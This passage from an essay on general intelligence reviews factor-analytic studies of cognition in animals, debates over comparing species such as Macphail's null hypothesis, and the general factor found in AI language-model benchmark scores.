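Flaim and Blaisdell's own study shows how much the results can depend on a single task. They tested 22 pigeons, aged 1 to 18 years, at a touchscreen. The pigeons learned which animal pictures went with which food pictures, switched colors when the rewarded color changed, remembered a color for up to eight seconds, and, in a reaction-time task, pecked a circle when it lit up. Some of the correlations were negative, and the first two components explained nearly equal shares of the variance, 36% and 32%. When Flaim and Blaisdell left out the reaction times, the first component explained 44 or 45%, and all the remaining measures loaded positively on it.

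They left out reaction times because they could not separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. Even so, the remaining evidence for *g* is thin. The picture task had a loading of only 0.16 to 0.25, and two of the other three measures came from the same memory task. One of the six correlations was still slightly negative, so the pigeons did not show a complete positive manifold, although all the loadings were positive.

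Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, studied the choice of tasks more systematically. They gave nine tasks to 31 young pheasants and found a first factor that explained 24% of the variance. They checked this against chance with *parallel analysis*, which means shuffling the scores many times to remove any real connection between tasks and measuring how large a first factor the shuffled scores produce. The real factor was no larger than chance could explain.

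Then they tried every possible set of six tasks. Of the 84 sets, 14 gave a first factor that passed the test and explained 28 to 35% of the variance. Chance alone would produce about four. But the sets overlap heavily, and most of the 14 included the same few tasks. In those sets, the pheasants that were good at catching a moving worm and at relearning a color also tended to be worse at reaching around a clear barrier. Whether a researcher reported *g* in pheasants could therefore have depended on which six tasks they chose, whereas in people different batteries give nearly the same *g*.

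In *No evidence for general intelligence in a fish* (2022), Aellen, Burkart and Bshary report the clearest negative result. They tested 69 wild-caught cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, on three tasks. The fish had to change plates when the food moved, swim around a barrier, and choose the plate with more squares. The correlations between pairs of tasks were 0.03, −0.14 and −0.05, none distinguishable from zero. Yet the first principal component explained 38.5% of the variance, about as much as in mice.

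With only three tasks, however, the first component always accounts for at least a third of the variance, so the average correlations in the last column of this table are much more informative than the percentages. The correlations for mice are derived from the percentages, and the others come from the published correlations.

| Species | Measures | First component | If tasks were unrelated | Average correlation |
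|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 5 | 38–43% | 20% | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | 44–45% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Cleaner fish | 3 | 38.5% | 33% | −0.05 |

Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability*, reanalyzed the fish data by giving the tasks equal weights. They found that the general factor's share of the variance did not differ significantly from its share in 12 other groups of animals. This is only weak support for a general factor in the fish, because with the correlations that Aellen and colleagues report, an equally weighted sum of the three tasks accounts for about 30% of the variance, less than it would if the tasks were unrelated.

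Aellen and colleagues argue that their result counts against some critics' view that *g* is just a side effect of how brains are built. These critics reason that any two tasks will use some of the same nerve cells, but if this produced *g* in all brains, fish should have it too. Mammals and birds have brains about ten times as large as those of fish of the same body size, and Aellen and colleagues suggest that these larger brains may combine separate abilities in a way that fish brains don't.

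That is possible, but three tasks and one species are limited evidence for it, as they acknowledge. They gave the fish a second test of self-control, in which a fish could eat more by avoiding its favorite food, and scores on it correlated at −0.28 with scores on the barrier task. If scores on two tests of self-control don't correlate positively, at least one of the tests is probably not measuring self-control, and the lack of correlations between such tests is weak evidence about whether fish have general intelligence.

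### From a factor to general intelligence

Even if a test battery gives a convincing *g*, that factor may not be general intelligence. In their 2017 review, which appeared before the studies of pigeons, pheasants and cleaner fish, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik concluded that the findings in rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. They worded this cautiously because they distinguish psychometric *g*, a pattern in scores, from the ability to reason and respond flexibly to new problems. An animal could score high on *g* without having much of that ability.

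They therefore asked researchers to validate *g* with further evidence, especially in primates. If *g* reflects flexible reasoning, animals with high scores should also do well on new problems that can't be solved by habit, and they should have good *executive functions*, such as working memory and self-control. Tasks that need more reasoning should also have higher loadings. The link between *g* and working memory in mice is evidence of this kind. The tamarins' results fit too, since grabbing a swinging raisin had the lowest loading, but Banerjee and colleagues warn that some tasks may have had low loadings only because they were less reliable.

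Burkart and colleagues also respond to the view that animal minds consist of *modules*, specialized abilities that evolved separately to solve particular problems. They distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically and have fixed content, from secondary modules, which are skills that an animal has learned and practiced until they became automatic, as reading does in people. A fast, specialized skill in an adult animal is therefore not evidence against general intelligence, since the animal may have acquired it through general intelligence.

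This seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test. A defender could call any specialized skill a secondary module. To prevent this, researchers would have to show that the skill depends on experience, for example by raising some animals without the chance to practice it. Burkart and colleagues expect the mix of primary and secondary modules to vary widely between species, and they proposed tests to measure it.

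### Weak correlations and unreliable tasks

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) analysed correlations between cognitive abilities rather than the first factors that others had reported. Across 555 correlations, they found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, which they call relatively weak support for general intelligence. If ten tasks all correlated at 0.185, the first component would explain 27% of the variance, compared with 37% if they all correlated at 0.3.

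The average is low but above zero. Aellen and colleagues note that the correlations in Poirier's analysis were significantly positive in all four mammal species and five of the seven bird species. The average is also about the same as the 0.19 that the formula gives for the four UK Biobank tests, which nobody takes as evidence that British adults lack *g*.

Some of the weakness must come from the tests. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species to measure how consistent animals' scores are. *Repeatability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It would be 1 if every animal got the same score each time, and 0 if one animal's scores were no more alike than scores from different animals. When animals repeated the same task, average repeatability was between 0.15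 and 0.28, depending on what the researchers adjusted for. For two different tasks meant to measure the same ability, it was between 0.20 and 0.27.

The second result is worrying because two tests of the same ability correlate hardly any better than Poirier's tests of different abilities. The comparison is rough, since the two analyses used different studies, but the pheasants show the same pattern within a single group of birds. Van Horik and colleagues taught them to choose green over blue and later to choose yellow over pink. The two tasks were identical except for the colors, yet the correlation between them was −0.07. When scores on two such similar learning tests don't correlate, we can't use either test to find out whether a pheasant's learning is connected to its memory.

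Spearman recognized that unreliable tests weaken observed correlations. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.6 and each test has a repeatability of 0.28, we should expect to observe a correlation of 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.17, which is close to Poirier's average. On its own, the low average is compatible with either a strong *g* measured with unreliable tests or a weak *g* measured with more reliable ones.

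### Hunger, boldness and learning about rewards

Independent errors can hide *g*, and an influence that affects every test can be mistaken for it. In most of these experiments the animals work for food, so a hungrier animal may try harder at every task and score higher on all of them. The causal claim would then be true of these animals, but the common cause would be hunger rather than intelligence.

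Boldness could have a similar effect. In the study of dogs, the general factor correlated at 0.47 with how active a dog was in an unfamiliar room and at 0.46 with its preference for a new toy. Bognár and colleagues count these correlations in favor of the factor, because exploration goes with good cognitive performance in many species. They could also count against it, because a dog that tries more things will find more food whether or not it is clever. But a correlation of 0.47 means that activity shares only about 22% of the factor's variance, so activity can't fully explain the factor. Dogs with high scores on the factor also learned a separate task in fewer trials.

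Age is easier to control for, because researchers usually know it. Older pigeons tended to be slower and to learn the pictures less well, which may be why scores on those two tasks were correlated. Older dogs had lower general scores, but when Bognár and colleagues removed the effect of age, the first factor's share of the variance fell only from 30% to 28%.

Boldness can also affect which animals get tested. Only 31 of 200 pheasants completed all the tasks, which required birds to enter the testing area voluntarily. If shy birds stayed away, the correlations between task scores might be stronger or weaker in the remaining birds than in pheasants generally.

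Associative learning is the hardest case. To learn a color, a location or a new rule for finding food, an animal must notice what predicts a reward, and an animal that does this quickly will do well on most batteries. A factor produced this way may not be an imitation of *g*. If it reflected the capacity Macphail meant, for learning which events lead to which, it would deserve to be called general, but it would not be the flexible reasoning that Burkart and colleagues mean.

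The general factor in animals might not be the same thing as human *g*. Flaim and Blaisdell point out that when children had to learn which picture earned a reward, their success was unrelated to their IQ. Harder tasks, such as learning pairs of unrelated words, do correlate with *g* in people. In mice and birds, even performance on simple tasks like the picture one is related to the general factor. One explanation is that these tasks are harder for an animal that has never seen anything like them.

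### More animals, more trials and experiments

Larger samples would solve some of these problems. If two tasks really correlate at 0.2, a study of 22 animals could easily find anything from −0.24 to 0.57. With 200 animals, the range would be 0.06 to 0.33. Researchers could then tell whether all the correlations in a battery are positive, and they would seldom mistake a real factor for chance when using parallel analysis. If they also used more tasks, they could compare several models of how abilities are related, which the studies of pigeons and tamarins were too small to do well.

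But adding animals doesn't make a test more reliable. In the example with a true correlation of 0.6, testing ten times as many animals would only estimate the weakened correlation of 0.17 more precisely. Testing the same animals four times and averaging their scores would raise the expected correlation to 0.37. Repeated testing has limits, though, because animals learn from it. Cauchoix and colleagues found that average repeatability was 0.42 in analyses with two or three repetitions but only 0.22 in those with seven or more. In pigeons, scores on the first two changes of the rewarded color were unrelated to scores on the later changes, which agreed well with one another. The later changes may have measured a different ability.

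Testing more animals would measure the effects of hunger or boldness more accurately but would not remove them. Researchers need to record how eager each animal is, for example by timing how quickly it takes free food, and to include tasks with rewards other than food. A larger sample also would not help if all the tasks were spatial, or if the researchers had picked one of the few sets of tasks that happen to give a general factor.

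Correlations alone cannot settle what causes *g* in animals or people. But researchers can control animals' upbringing and alter their brains in ways that would be unethical with children. For example, they could improve one narrow process in young mice and test whether the gains were limited to tasks that use it, as Thomson's theory predicts, or spread to other abilities as the mice grew, as mutualism predicts.

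## Comparing one species with another

To compare the intelligence of species, researchers give several species the same tests, average each species' scores on each test, and correlate the averages. They call the general factor in these averages capital *G*. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, describe it as an IQ-like score for a whole species. Separate general factors within mice and within dogs would not show which species is more intelligent.

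### *G* without *g*, and *g* without *G*

Three invented species average 10, 20 and 30 on a memory test, and each has the same average on a reasoning test. Each species has four members. One scores a point above the species' average on both tests, one a point below on both, one a point above on memory and a point below on reasoning, and one the reverse. The two tests correlate at 0 within each species, so there is no *g*, but they correlate at 1 across the species averages, so *G* is as strong as it can be.

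Now suppose that half the members of each species score one point above the species average on both tests and the other half score one point below. The tests then correlate at 1 within every species, so each species has a perfect *g*. But if the species averages are 10, 20 and 30 on memory and 20, 10 and 20 on reasoning, the averages correlate at 0, so there is no *G*.

In nature, a change in the brain could improve all of a species' abilities and spread to every member. The species would then rise on *G*, but the change would add nothing to *g*, because the members would not differ in it. Illness in infancy might add to *g* instead, by lowering all the abilities of some individuals in every species without putting any species ahead of another. Banerjee and colleagues tested individual tamarins partly because they thought it unclear whether the correlations across primate species had the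 same kind of cause as human *g*.

### The case for *G* in primates

The main experimental evidence for *G* comes from old studies that Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, analyzed together. They collected 30 test procedures that had ranked some of 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques). The procedures covered nine kinds of problem, such as pulling whichever of several crossed strings had food on the end, or remembering for some seconds where food was. Their model gives genus $i$ a performance in procedure $j$ of

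$$Z_{ij} = \theta_i + \eta_{i,k(j)} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the overall ability of the genus, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. The middle term is a bonus or penalty that the genus gets on every procedure of kind $k(j)$. For example, if spider monkeys were specialists in string problems, they would have a large bonus on those problems.

No such bonus or penalty was distinguishable from zero. When Deaner and colleagues dropped the middle term and kept only one number per genus, the model still ordered two genera correctly in 194 of 229 comparisons (84.7%). When they removed procedures so that no animal counted twice, the figure was 88.6%.

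These percentages are less impressive than they look. The model had already used the same comparisons to estimate the abilities, so the percentages measure its fit to old results rather than its ability to predict new ones. Eight of the 24 genera appear in only one procedure, so their "general" ability is estimated from that procedure alone. Deaner and colleagues also left out procedures that had shown no differences between genera, and none of the problems they included was social.

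Still, the ranking only partly follows how closely each genus is related to us. The great apes ranked clearly above every other group, but gibbons, which are also apes, ranked level with the monkeys of Africa and Asia. Spider monkeys did much better than the other monkeys of the Americas. Deaner and colleagues rejected the *scala naturae* and said their result gave no reason to bring it back.

They also saw that a genus could do well on every task because it had several separate abilities that had evolved together. To check for this, they suggested testing whether the same individuals do well on every task, which would favor a single ability. But this test could mislead, as the invented species show. If one ability varied greatly between genera but hardly at all within them, individuals would show no *g* even though that ability produced *G*.

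In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, tactical deception and extractive foraging (getting at hidden food such as nuts or grubs) in 62 primate species. They corrected for research effort, because well-studied species generate more reports. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and the first component accounted for more than 65% of the variance. If every pair of measures correlated equally, the correlations would be about 0.56, roughly twice those in mice. The higher figure doesn't make *G* more fundamental than *g*, because averaging over many animals removes much of the error that weakens correlations between individuals.

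The counts included social behavior, which Deaner and colleagues had no data on. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, note that social and ecological intelligence appear to go together in primates, though some researchers had expected them to be independent. *G* may not be unique to primates. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) describes similar counts for birds and takes the positive correlations as a sign that general processes are more widespread than researchers had thought.

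One weakness is that most of the cases come from a few genera. According to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, an earlier count found that 96% of recorded tool use in primates came from three genera: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins. Two of the three are great apes and may have inherited their abilities from a common ancestor, in which case they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Reader and colleagues partly addressed this problem by tracing high scores to at least four separate origins, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. Because these origins are independent, they are better evidence than dozens of related cases would be, though four is still a small number.

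Both sets of scores increase with brain size. Reader and colleagues' composite also correlated with how well species learned in captivity. In 2007 Deaner, Karin Isler and others reported that overall brain size predicted the genus scores better than the *encephalization quotient*, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. The rule can't extend far beyond primates, though. A cow has a larger brain than a macaque, and a raven's brain is much smaller than a macaque's but has far more densely packed neurons.

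### One battery for many species

Deaner and colleagues had to combine experiments that different researchers had run in different ways. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues avoided this by giving the same 16 tasks, the Primate Cognition Test Battery, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten of the tasks are physical, such as finding food hidden under one of three cups after the experimenter has swapped the cups around. The other six are social. In one, a person tries and fails to get into one of two cups, and the subject has to work out that this cup holds the food.

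The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes 33 to 36%. If children simply had more of one general ability than chimpanzees, they should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the difference lay in special skills for learning from other people.

Other researchers then gave the battery to more species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer tested macaques and baboons (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012), and Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler tested three species of lemur (*The lemur baseline*, 2020). Pika, Sima and colleagues adapted the tasks for ravens, which point with their beaks (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, 2020).

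The table compares each species with chimpanzees. "Similar" means the researchers found no clear difference, and percentages show the share of answers that were correct. The entries for children give one overall result for the physical tasks (the first three columns of results) and one for the social tasks. The causality results exclude a task that required raking in food with a stick.

| Species | Number tested | Space | Quantities | Causality | Communication | Theory of mind |
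|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | similar | similar | similar | higher | higher |
| Orangutans | 32 | lower | similar | similar | similar | similar |
| Baboons | 5 | similar (69%) | similar (66%) | similar (61%) | similar (69%) | similar (57%) |
| Macaques | 13 | lower (54%) | similar (67%) | similar (62%) | similar (53%) | higher (59%) |
| Ruffed lemurs | 13 | lower (47%) | similar (66%) | similar (68%) | similar (53%) | similar (51%) |
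| Ring-tailed lemurs | 27 | lower (44%) | lower (59%) | similar (64%) | similar (50%) | higher (57%) |
| Mouse lemurs | 9–15 | lower (51%) | similar (64%) | lower (59%) | similar (52%) | similar (41%) |
| Ravens | 8 | lower | similar | slightly lower | slightly lower | similar |

Only the space column looks much like the ranking that Deaner and colleagues found. Chimpanzees were better than macaques at keeping track of hidden food but worse on the theory-of-mind tasks, so neither species did better in every area. Brain size predicts little outside the space column. A chimpanzee's brain has more than 200 times the volume of a mouse lemur's, yet the two species did about equally well with quantities.

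This is evidence against a strong *G*, but it doesn't show that a mouse lemur is nearly as intelligent as a chimpanzee. With only five baboons, a sizable difference could easily go unnoticed. The tasks also leave little room for differences to appear. In a choice between two cups, an animal that knows the answer on a share $k$ of the trials and guesses on the rest is right on $k + (1-k)/2$ of them. A score of 66% therefore means knowing the answer on about a third of trials, and 59% on about a fifth.

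Guessing may be a sensible strategy when it gets an animal a raisin half the time. Fichtel and colleagues cite a memory experiment in which marmosets and squirrel monkeys performed better when the number of cups rose from two to nine and guesses rarely succeeded. They also point out that some fish and insects can tell quantities apart, so quantity tasks may be too easy to reveal differences between primate species.

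The column headings may also be misleading. "Theory of mind" averages scores on two tasks, following a person's gaze and choosing the cup that a person is trying to get into. Ring-tailed lemurs scored 30% on the first, which chance could explain, and 84% on the second. An animal can pass the second by going to the cup nearest the person's hand, without thinking about anyone's intentions. Pika and colleagues mention a reanalysis of the original data from chimpanzees and children that did not support the division into physical and social abilities and instead found a separate factor for space.

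A single task can also change how species compare. If the stick task counts toward causality, chimpanzees beat every other nonhuman primate in the table. No monkey got the food, and only one lemur did. But wild macaques of the species tested crack shellfish with stones, so the tested macaques may have failed because raking requires a finer grip than they have, not because they didn't understand the problem.

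### Macphail's challenge

Difficulties like this led Macphail to argue in 1985 that, leaving humans aside, there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" in intelligence. A difference is qualitative if one species has a mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, for example by solving problems faster. Macphail made an exception for humans because he thought only we have a special device for acquiring language.

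He accepted that goldfish and monkeys get different scores, but thought that *contextual variables* could explain the differences. This was Bitterman's term for conditions such as what a task demands of an animal's senses and movements, how hungry the animal is and how much it likes the reward. Nobody can list every such condition, so nobody can prove that an animal failed for lack of intelligence, which makes failure much harder to interpret than success.

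Contextual variables can produce false differences between species. New Caledonian crows did badly on a self-control test like the tamarins' barrier task, in which an animal must stop searching where the food used to be. But Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, report that crows did about as well as great apes after they had practiced following human hands.

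Four parrot species performed at chance on all six parts of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, although parrots do very well in many other experiments. The ravens had worked with the two people who raised them by hand, while the parrots had worked with ten people who had not raised them and four whom they didn't know. Pika and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the difference between the ravens' and parrots' results.

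The same doubt applies to the battery's most famous result, the gap between children and apes in social scores. The experimenters were human, so only the children took the social tasks with a member of their own species. Schubiger and colleagues cite evidence that chimpanzees are better at finding hidden food when the experimenter competes for it than when the experimenter tries to help them. Learning from a helpful stranger may come more naturally to a child than to a chimpanzee, so the gap could partly reflect how well the tests suit each species.

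*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) defends much of Macphail's position with a detailed example. A pigeon sees a sample shape and must then peck whichever of two shapes matches it. A bird that has learned the rule "choose the same one" should also succeed with new shapes, unlike a bird that has only memorized which side to peck for each arrangement. Most early experiments found no clear sign that pigeons had learned the rule, while monkeys learned it quite easily.

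Later experimenters made the pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the other shapes appeared, which forced them to attend to it. They also trained the birds with three shapes instead of two, which raised the number of arrangements to memorize from four to twelve. These pigeons did as well with new shapes as monkeys had after training with two shapes and a single response to the sample. Honeybees have also learned the rule and transferred it from one sense to another, which Colombo and Scarf say nobody had shown in nonhuman primates.

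Colombo and Scarf conclude that species differ in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions for them to succeed. This quantitative difference could be a real difference in intelligence, since an animal that needs less help to find a rule will find more rules in the wild. But it could also arise because people designed the task for animals that look at pictures roughly as people do. Pigeons might need less help than monkeys with a task first designed for pigeons.

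### Replies from bird research

Bastos and Taylor think that recent work on birds refutes Macphail. They argue that if contextual variables explained all differences in performance, those differences should grow with evolutionary distance, because it is harder to design a fair test for two very different animals. The results are often the opposite. Great apes, crows and parrots can all follow food in a closed container as the container moves behind a series of screens, and then work out where the food must have dropped out. Lemurs fail, even though they are much more closely related to apes than parrots are.

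The lemurs fail this test but pass an easier version in which the food stays visible as it moves between the screens, so they can evidently see the apparatus, want the food and make a choice. Bastos and Taylor recommend easier *baseline tasks* like this before any comparison. If an animal passes the baseline but fails the test, poor eyesight or lack of interest is a much less likely explanation.

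Comparisons within the crow family support the same conclusion. Crows and jays that store food do better on a spatial task than relatives that do not, but the two groups do equally well on a color task. A general lack of motivation does not explain this difference, because it would have affected both tasks.

The argument from evolutionary distance is weaker than the argument from baselines. Scientists have spent decades finding tests that suit apes, crows and parrots because they already thought these animals were clever, and few have made the same effort for doves or lemurs. Failures are also less likely to be published. But the baseline results are hard to reconcile with Macphail's claim that species never differ in intelligence.

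These findings do not establish *G* either, because the food-storing birds have an advantage in one ability, as a specialist would. The case for something more general rests on animals such as the kea, a New Zealand parrot. When shown two jars of mixed tokens, kea chose by the proportion of rewarding tokens and took account of a barrier inside the jar or an experimenter's known preference. Capuchin monkeys seem to have used a cruder rule, avoiding the jar with more unrewarding tokens. Combining different kinds of information in this way looks like flexible reasoning, but it concerns one type of problem, and ranking species by general intelligence would require testing them on many types.

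In 2021 Colombo, Scarf and Zentall summed up a collection of papers on Macphail's claim, including both of these reviews. Nearly all the contributors agreed with Macphail that vertebrates do not differ qualitatively, but most thought that they differ quantitatively. The agreement about qualitative differences may be partly due to the methods used, because, as Bastos and Taylor point out, researchers have seldom looked for different ways of thinking among animals.

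### What *G* would show if the tests were fair

Even perfectly fair tests would not settle what *G* is. In reply to the 2017 review by Burkart and colleagues, Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch wrote that positive correlations among all the tests are not evidence of domain-general intelligence. They were also uneasy about how the review used *g* and *G* and about ranking species. David Shuker and colleagues went further, writing that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of any mind, and that we cannot infer from a pattern of variation in scores whether the processes behind it are general or specialized.

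A species with a larger brain might have more of every specialized part, and so score well on every test without having any general ability. Similarly, larger species of mammals have larger hearts, livers and lungs, so a factor analysis of organ weights across species would find a very large general factor, even though these are separate organs.

Burkart and colleagues can accept that a factor proves little by itself, since they ask for outside evidence that high scores go with flexible reasoning. The best such evidence for *G* is that laboratory rankings of species agree with reports from the wild, which makes it unlikely that *G* is just a product of how psychologists design tests. But separate abilities that evolved together would also make a species do well both in the laboratory and in the wild, so the agreement supports the claim that *G* summarizes performance much more than the claim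 that *G* causes it.

Researchers could make some progress by comparing species that differ in brain size but live in similar ways, or that have similar-sized brains but live differently, and by including tasks that depend on very different parts of the brain. If a lineage's brain grew mainly in the regions that serve one ability and its other abilities stayed the same, as seems to have happened in *Heliconius* butterflies, then parts of the brain can evolve separately. The more often this happened, the less plausible a single capacity would be.

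### Bodies and the limits of convergence

Barton and Barrett, two of Shuker's coauthors, extended the objection in 2025. Macphail and most of his critics treat contextual variables as a nuisance to remove, but Barton and Barrett regard them as part of what researchers should study, because they doubt that anyone can separate thinking from sensing and moving.

One example is the test that the crows failed until they had practiced following hands. Human babies fail it too, by reaching for the old hiding place. But a baby who fails can pass if the experimenter weights the baby's arms during part of the test or stands the baby up. This shouldn't happen if the test measures only whether a baby has a stable idea of where the object is. In another experiment, researchers performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three species of monkey and found that a species' response depended on how far its thumbs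 could oppose its fingers.

The argument applies to *convergence*, the separate evolution of similar traits in distant lineages. Researchers often compare intelligence to flight, which birds and bats achieve with different wings. Barton and Barrett accept that animals can converge on similar behavior but doubt that similar processes must produce it. An octopus and an ape might both get food out of a jar but have almost nothing else in common. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring. Octopuses are also mostly solitary and short-lived, unlike the large-brained vertebrates people compare them to.

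They are equally skeptical about brain size. They compare arguing over which measure of the brain best captures intelligence to arguing over which measure of an engine best captures how it works. Larger engines may well give faster acceleration, but that explains little about how engines work or why they differ. Even among apes, parts of the brain expanded at different rates. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, expanded quickly relative to the neocortex, the outer layer usually credited with intelligence.

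The examples do not prove as much as Barton and Barrett want. The baby with weighted arms shows that performance depends on the body, which nobody disputes, and Macphail could have cited it as an example of a contextual variable. Showing that there is no separable ability underneath would take much more evidence. Still, the practical problem is serious, and it gets worse the further apart the species are. Baboons and macaques have similar hands and eyes, so if baboons do better when the cups change places, the difference probably reflects how the two species track objects. For an octopus and a baboon, there may be no version of the task that is the same for both, and without a common task their scores cannot be put on one scale.

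## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers can give thousands of language models exactly the same questions, which they can't do with animals as different as octopuses and baboons. They treat each model as a test-taker and each *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, as a test. Then they correlate the scores and extract factors, as Spearman did with schoolchildren. They usually find a general factor across AI models that accounts for more of the variance than *g* does in people.

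The general factor in AI benchmark scores is harder to interpret than *g* because models are not a natural population. Developers build each model to beat earlier ones, and they know many of the tests in advance. A sample of old and new models is a bit like a class in which some pupils are five and others fifteen. The older pupils would do better on every test, so scores would correlate strongly across tests even if abilities were unrelated among pupils of the same age.

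### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first analysis of this kind. It used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling (predicting how a text continues) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively.

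The reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on it, while no other model scored much more than 1 standard deviation above. These two models account for about 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27.

Finding three factors also doesn't rule out a general one. If 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, their unweighted sum accounts for 58% of the variance, and the first principal component accounts for at least as much. The three factors were correlated with each other, like Thurstone's abilities. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling.

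Burnell and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50). Because the models also differed in other ways, this only suggests that training can improve one ability while worsening another, rather than always raising or lowering a single capacity.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and common sense all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They cite average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

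Part of this difference comes from measuring the models more reliably. Models don't get tired or nervous, and some of the tests had more than a thousand questions. Ilić and Gignac put the typical reliability of the model tests at 0.97 and that of human subtests at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80. Spearman's correction for measurement error would therefore raise the human correlations to about 0.6 but the model correlations only to 0.75. The choice of tests probably explains some of the rest. Three of the 12 were knowledge tests that correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which is almost like counting one test three times. None of the 12 measured spatial ability.

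Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Gignac had already argued that language models may show only *achievement*, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training, rather than an ability to solve new problems. He and Ilić suspected that their factor might also reflect only achievement, but left the question open.

In the most recent large analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) examined 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and they adapted three tests from clinical psychology to look for something different.

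In one of these, the model has to find the missing pattern in a grid of shapes. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average on standard benchmarks. The comparison included at most ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. The general factor might leave out visual reasoning, but this result is too imprecise to tell. The average of all three new tests correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average, so on the whole the new tests fitted the general pattern.

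### "Claudiness"

A wider set of benchmarks gives a weaker factor. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham reported that the first component explained about half the variance in scores on benchmarks ranging from research-level mathematics to video games and operating a computer. Over many tests, half the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.5, which is close to the human figure. Burnham filled gaps in the data with estimates based on similar models, so the result is approximate.

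A second component was on the border of what chance could produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively poor at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

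This dimension may reflect little more than one company's priorities. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general level would predict. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since it was less than a point in two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If Anthropic's priorities change, the dimension could disappear without any change in how abilities are related inside a model.

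### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer studied how the general factor has changed over time, using published scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the table was empty, because early models never took the newer tests and developers stop reporting the older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects
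- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren
- MATH, problems from mathematics competitions
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions

The first component of these five accounted for 90% of the variance. Some of that comes from mixing old and new models, as with the pupils of different ages. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component's share fell to 77%. The correlations were all still positive, averaging 0.71, so a model that scored above the trend for its time in mathematics tended to do so in programming too.

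This is good evidence that the factor is not just a result of newer models being better, but it doesn't rule out other simple explanations, such as model size. Companies often release a large and a small model at about the same time, and the large one will usually be further above the line on every benchmark.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analyzed each separately, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

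| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the factor was strongest when every laboratory improved its models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data. It weakened when the laboratories began to specialize, especially after the release of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer.

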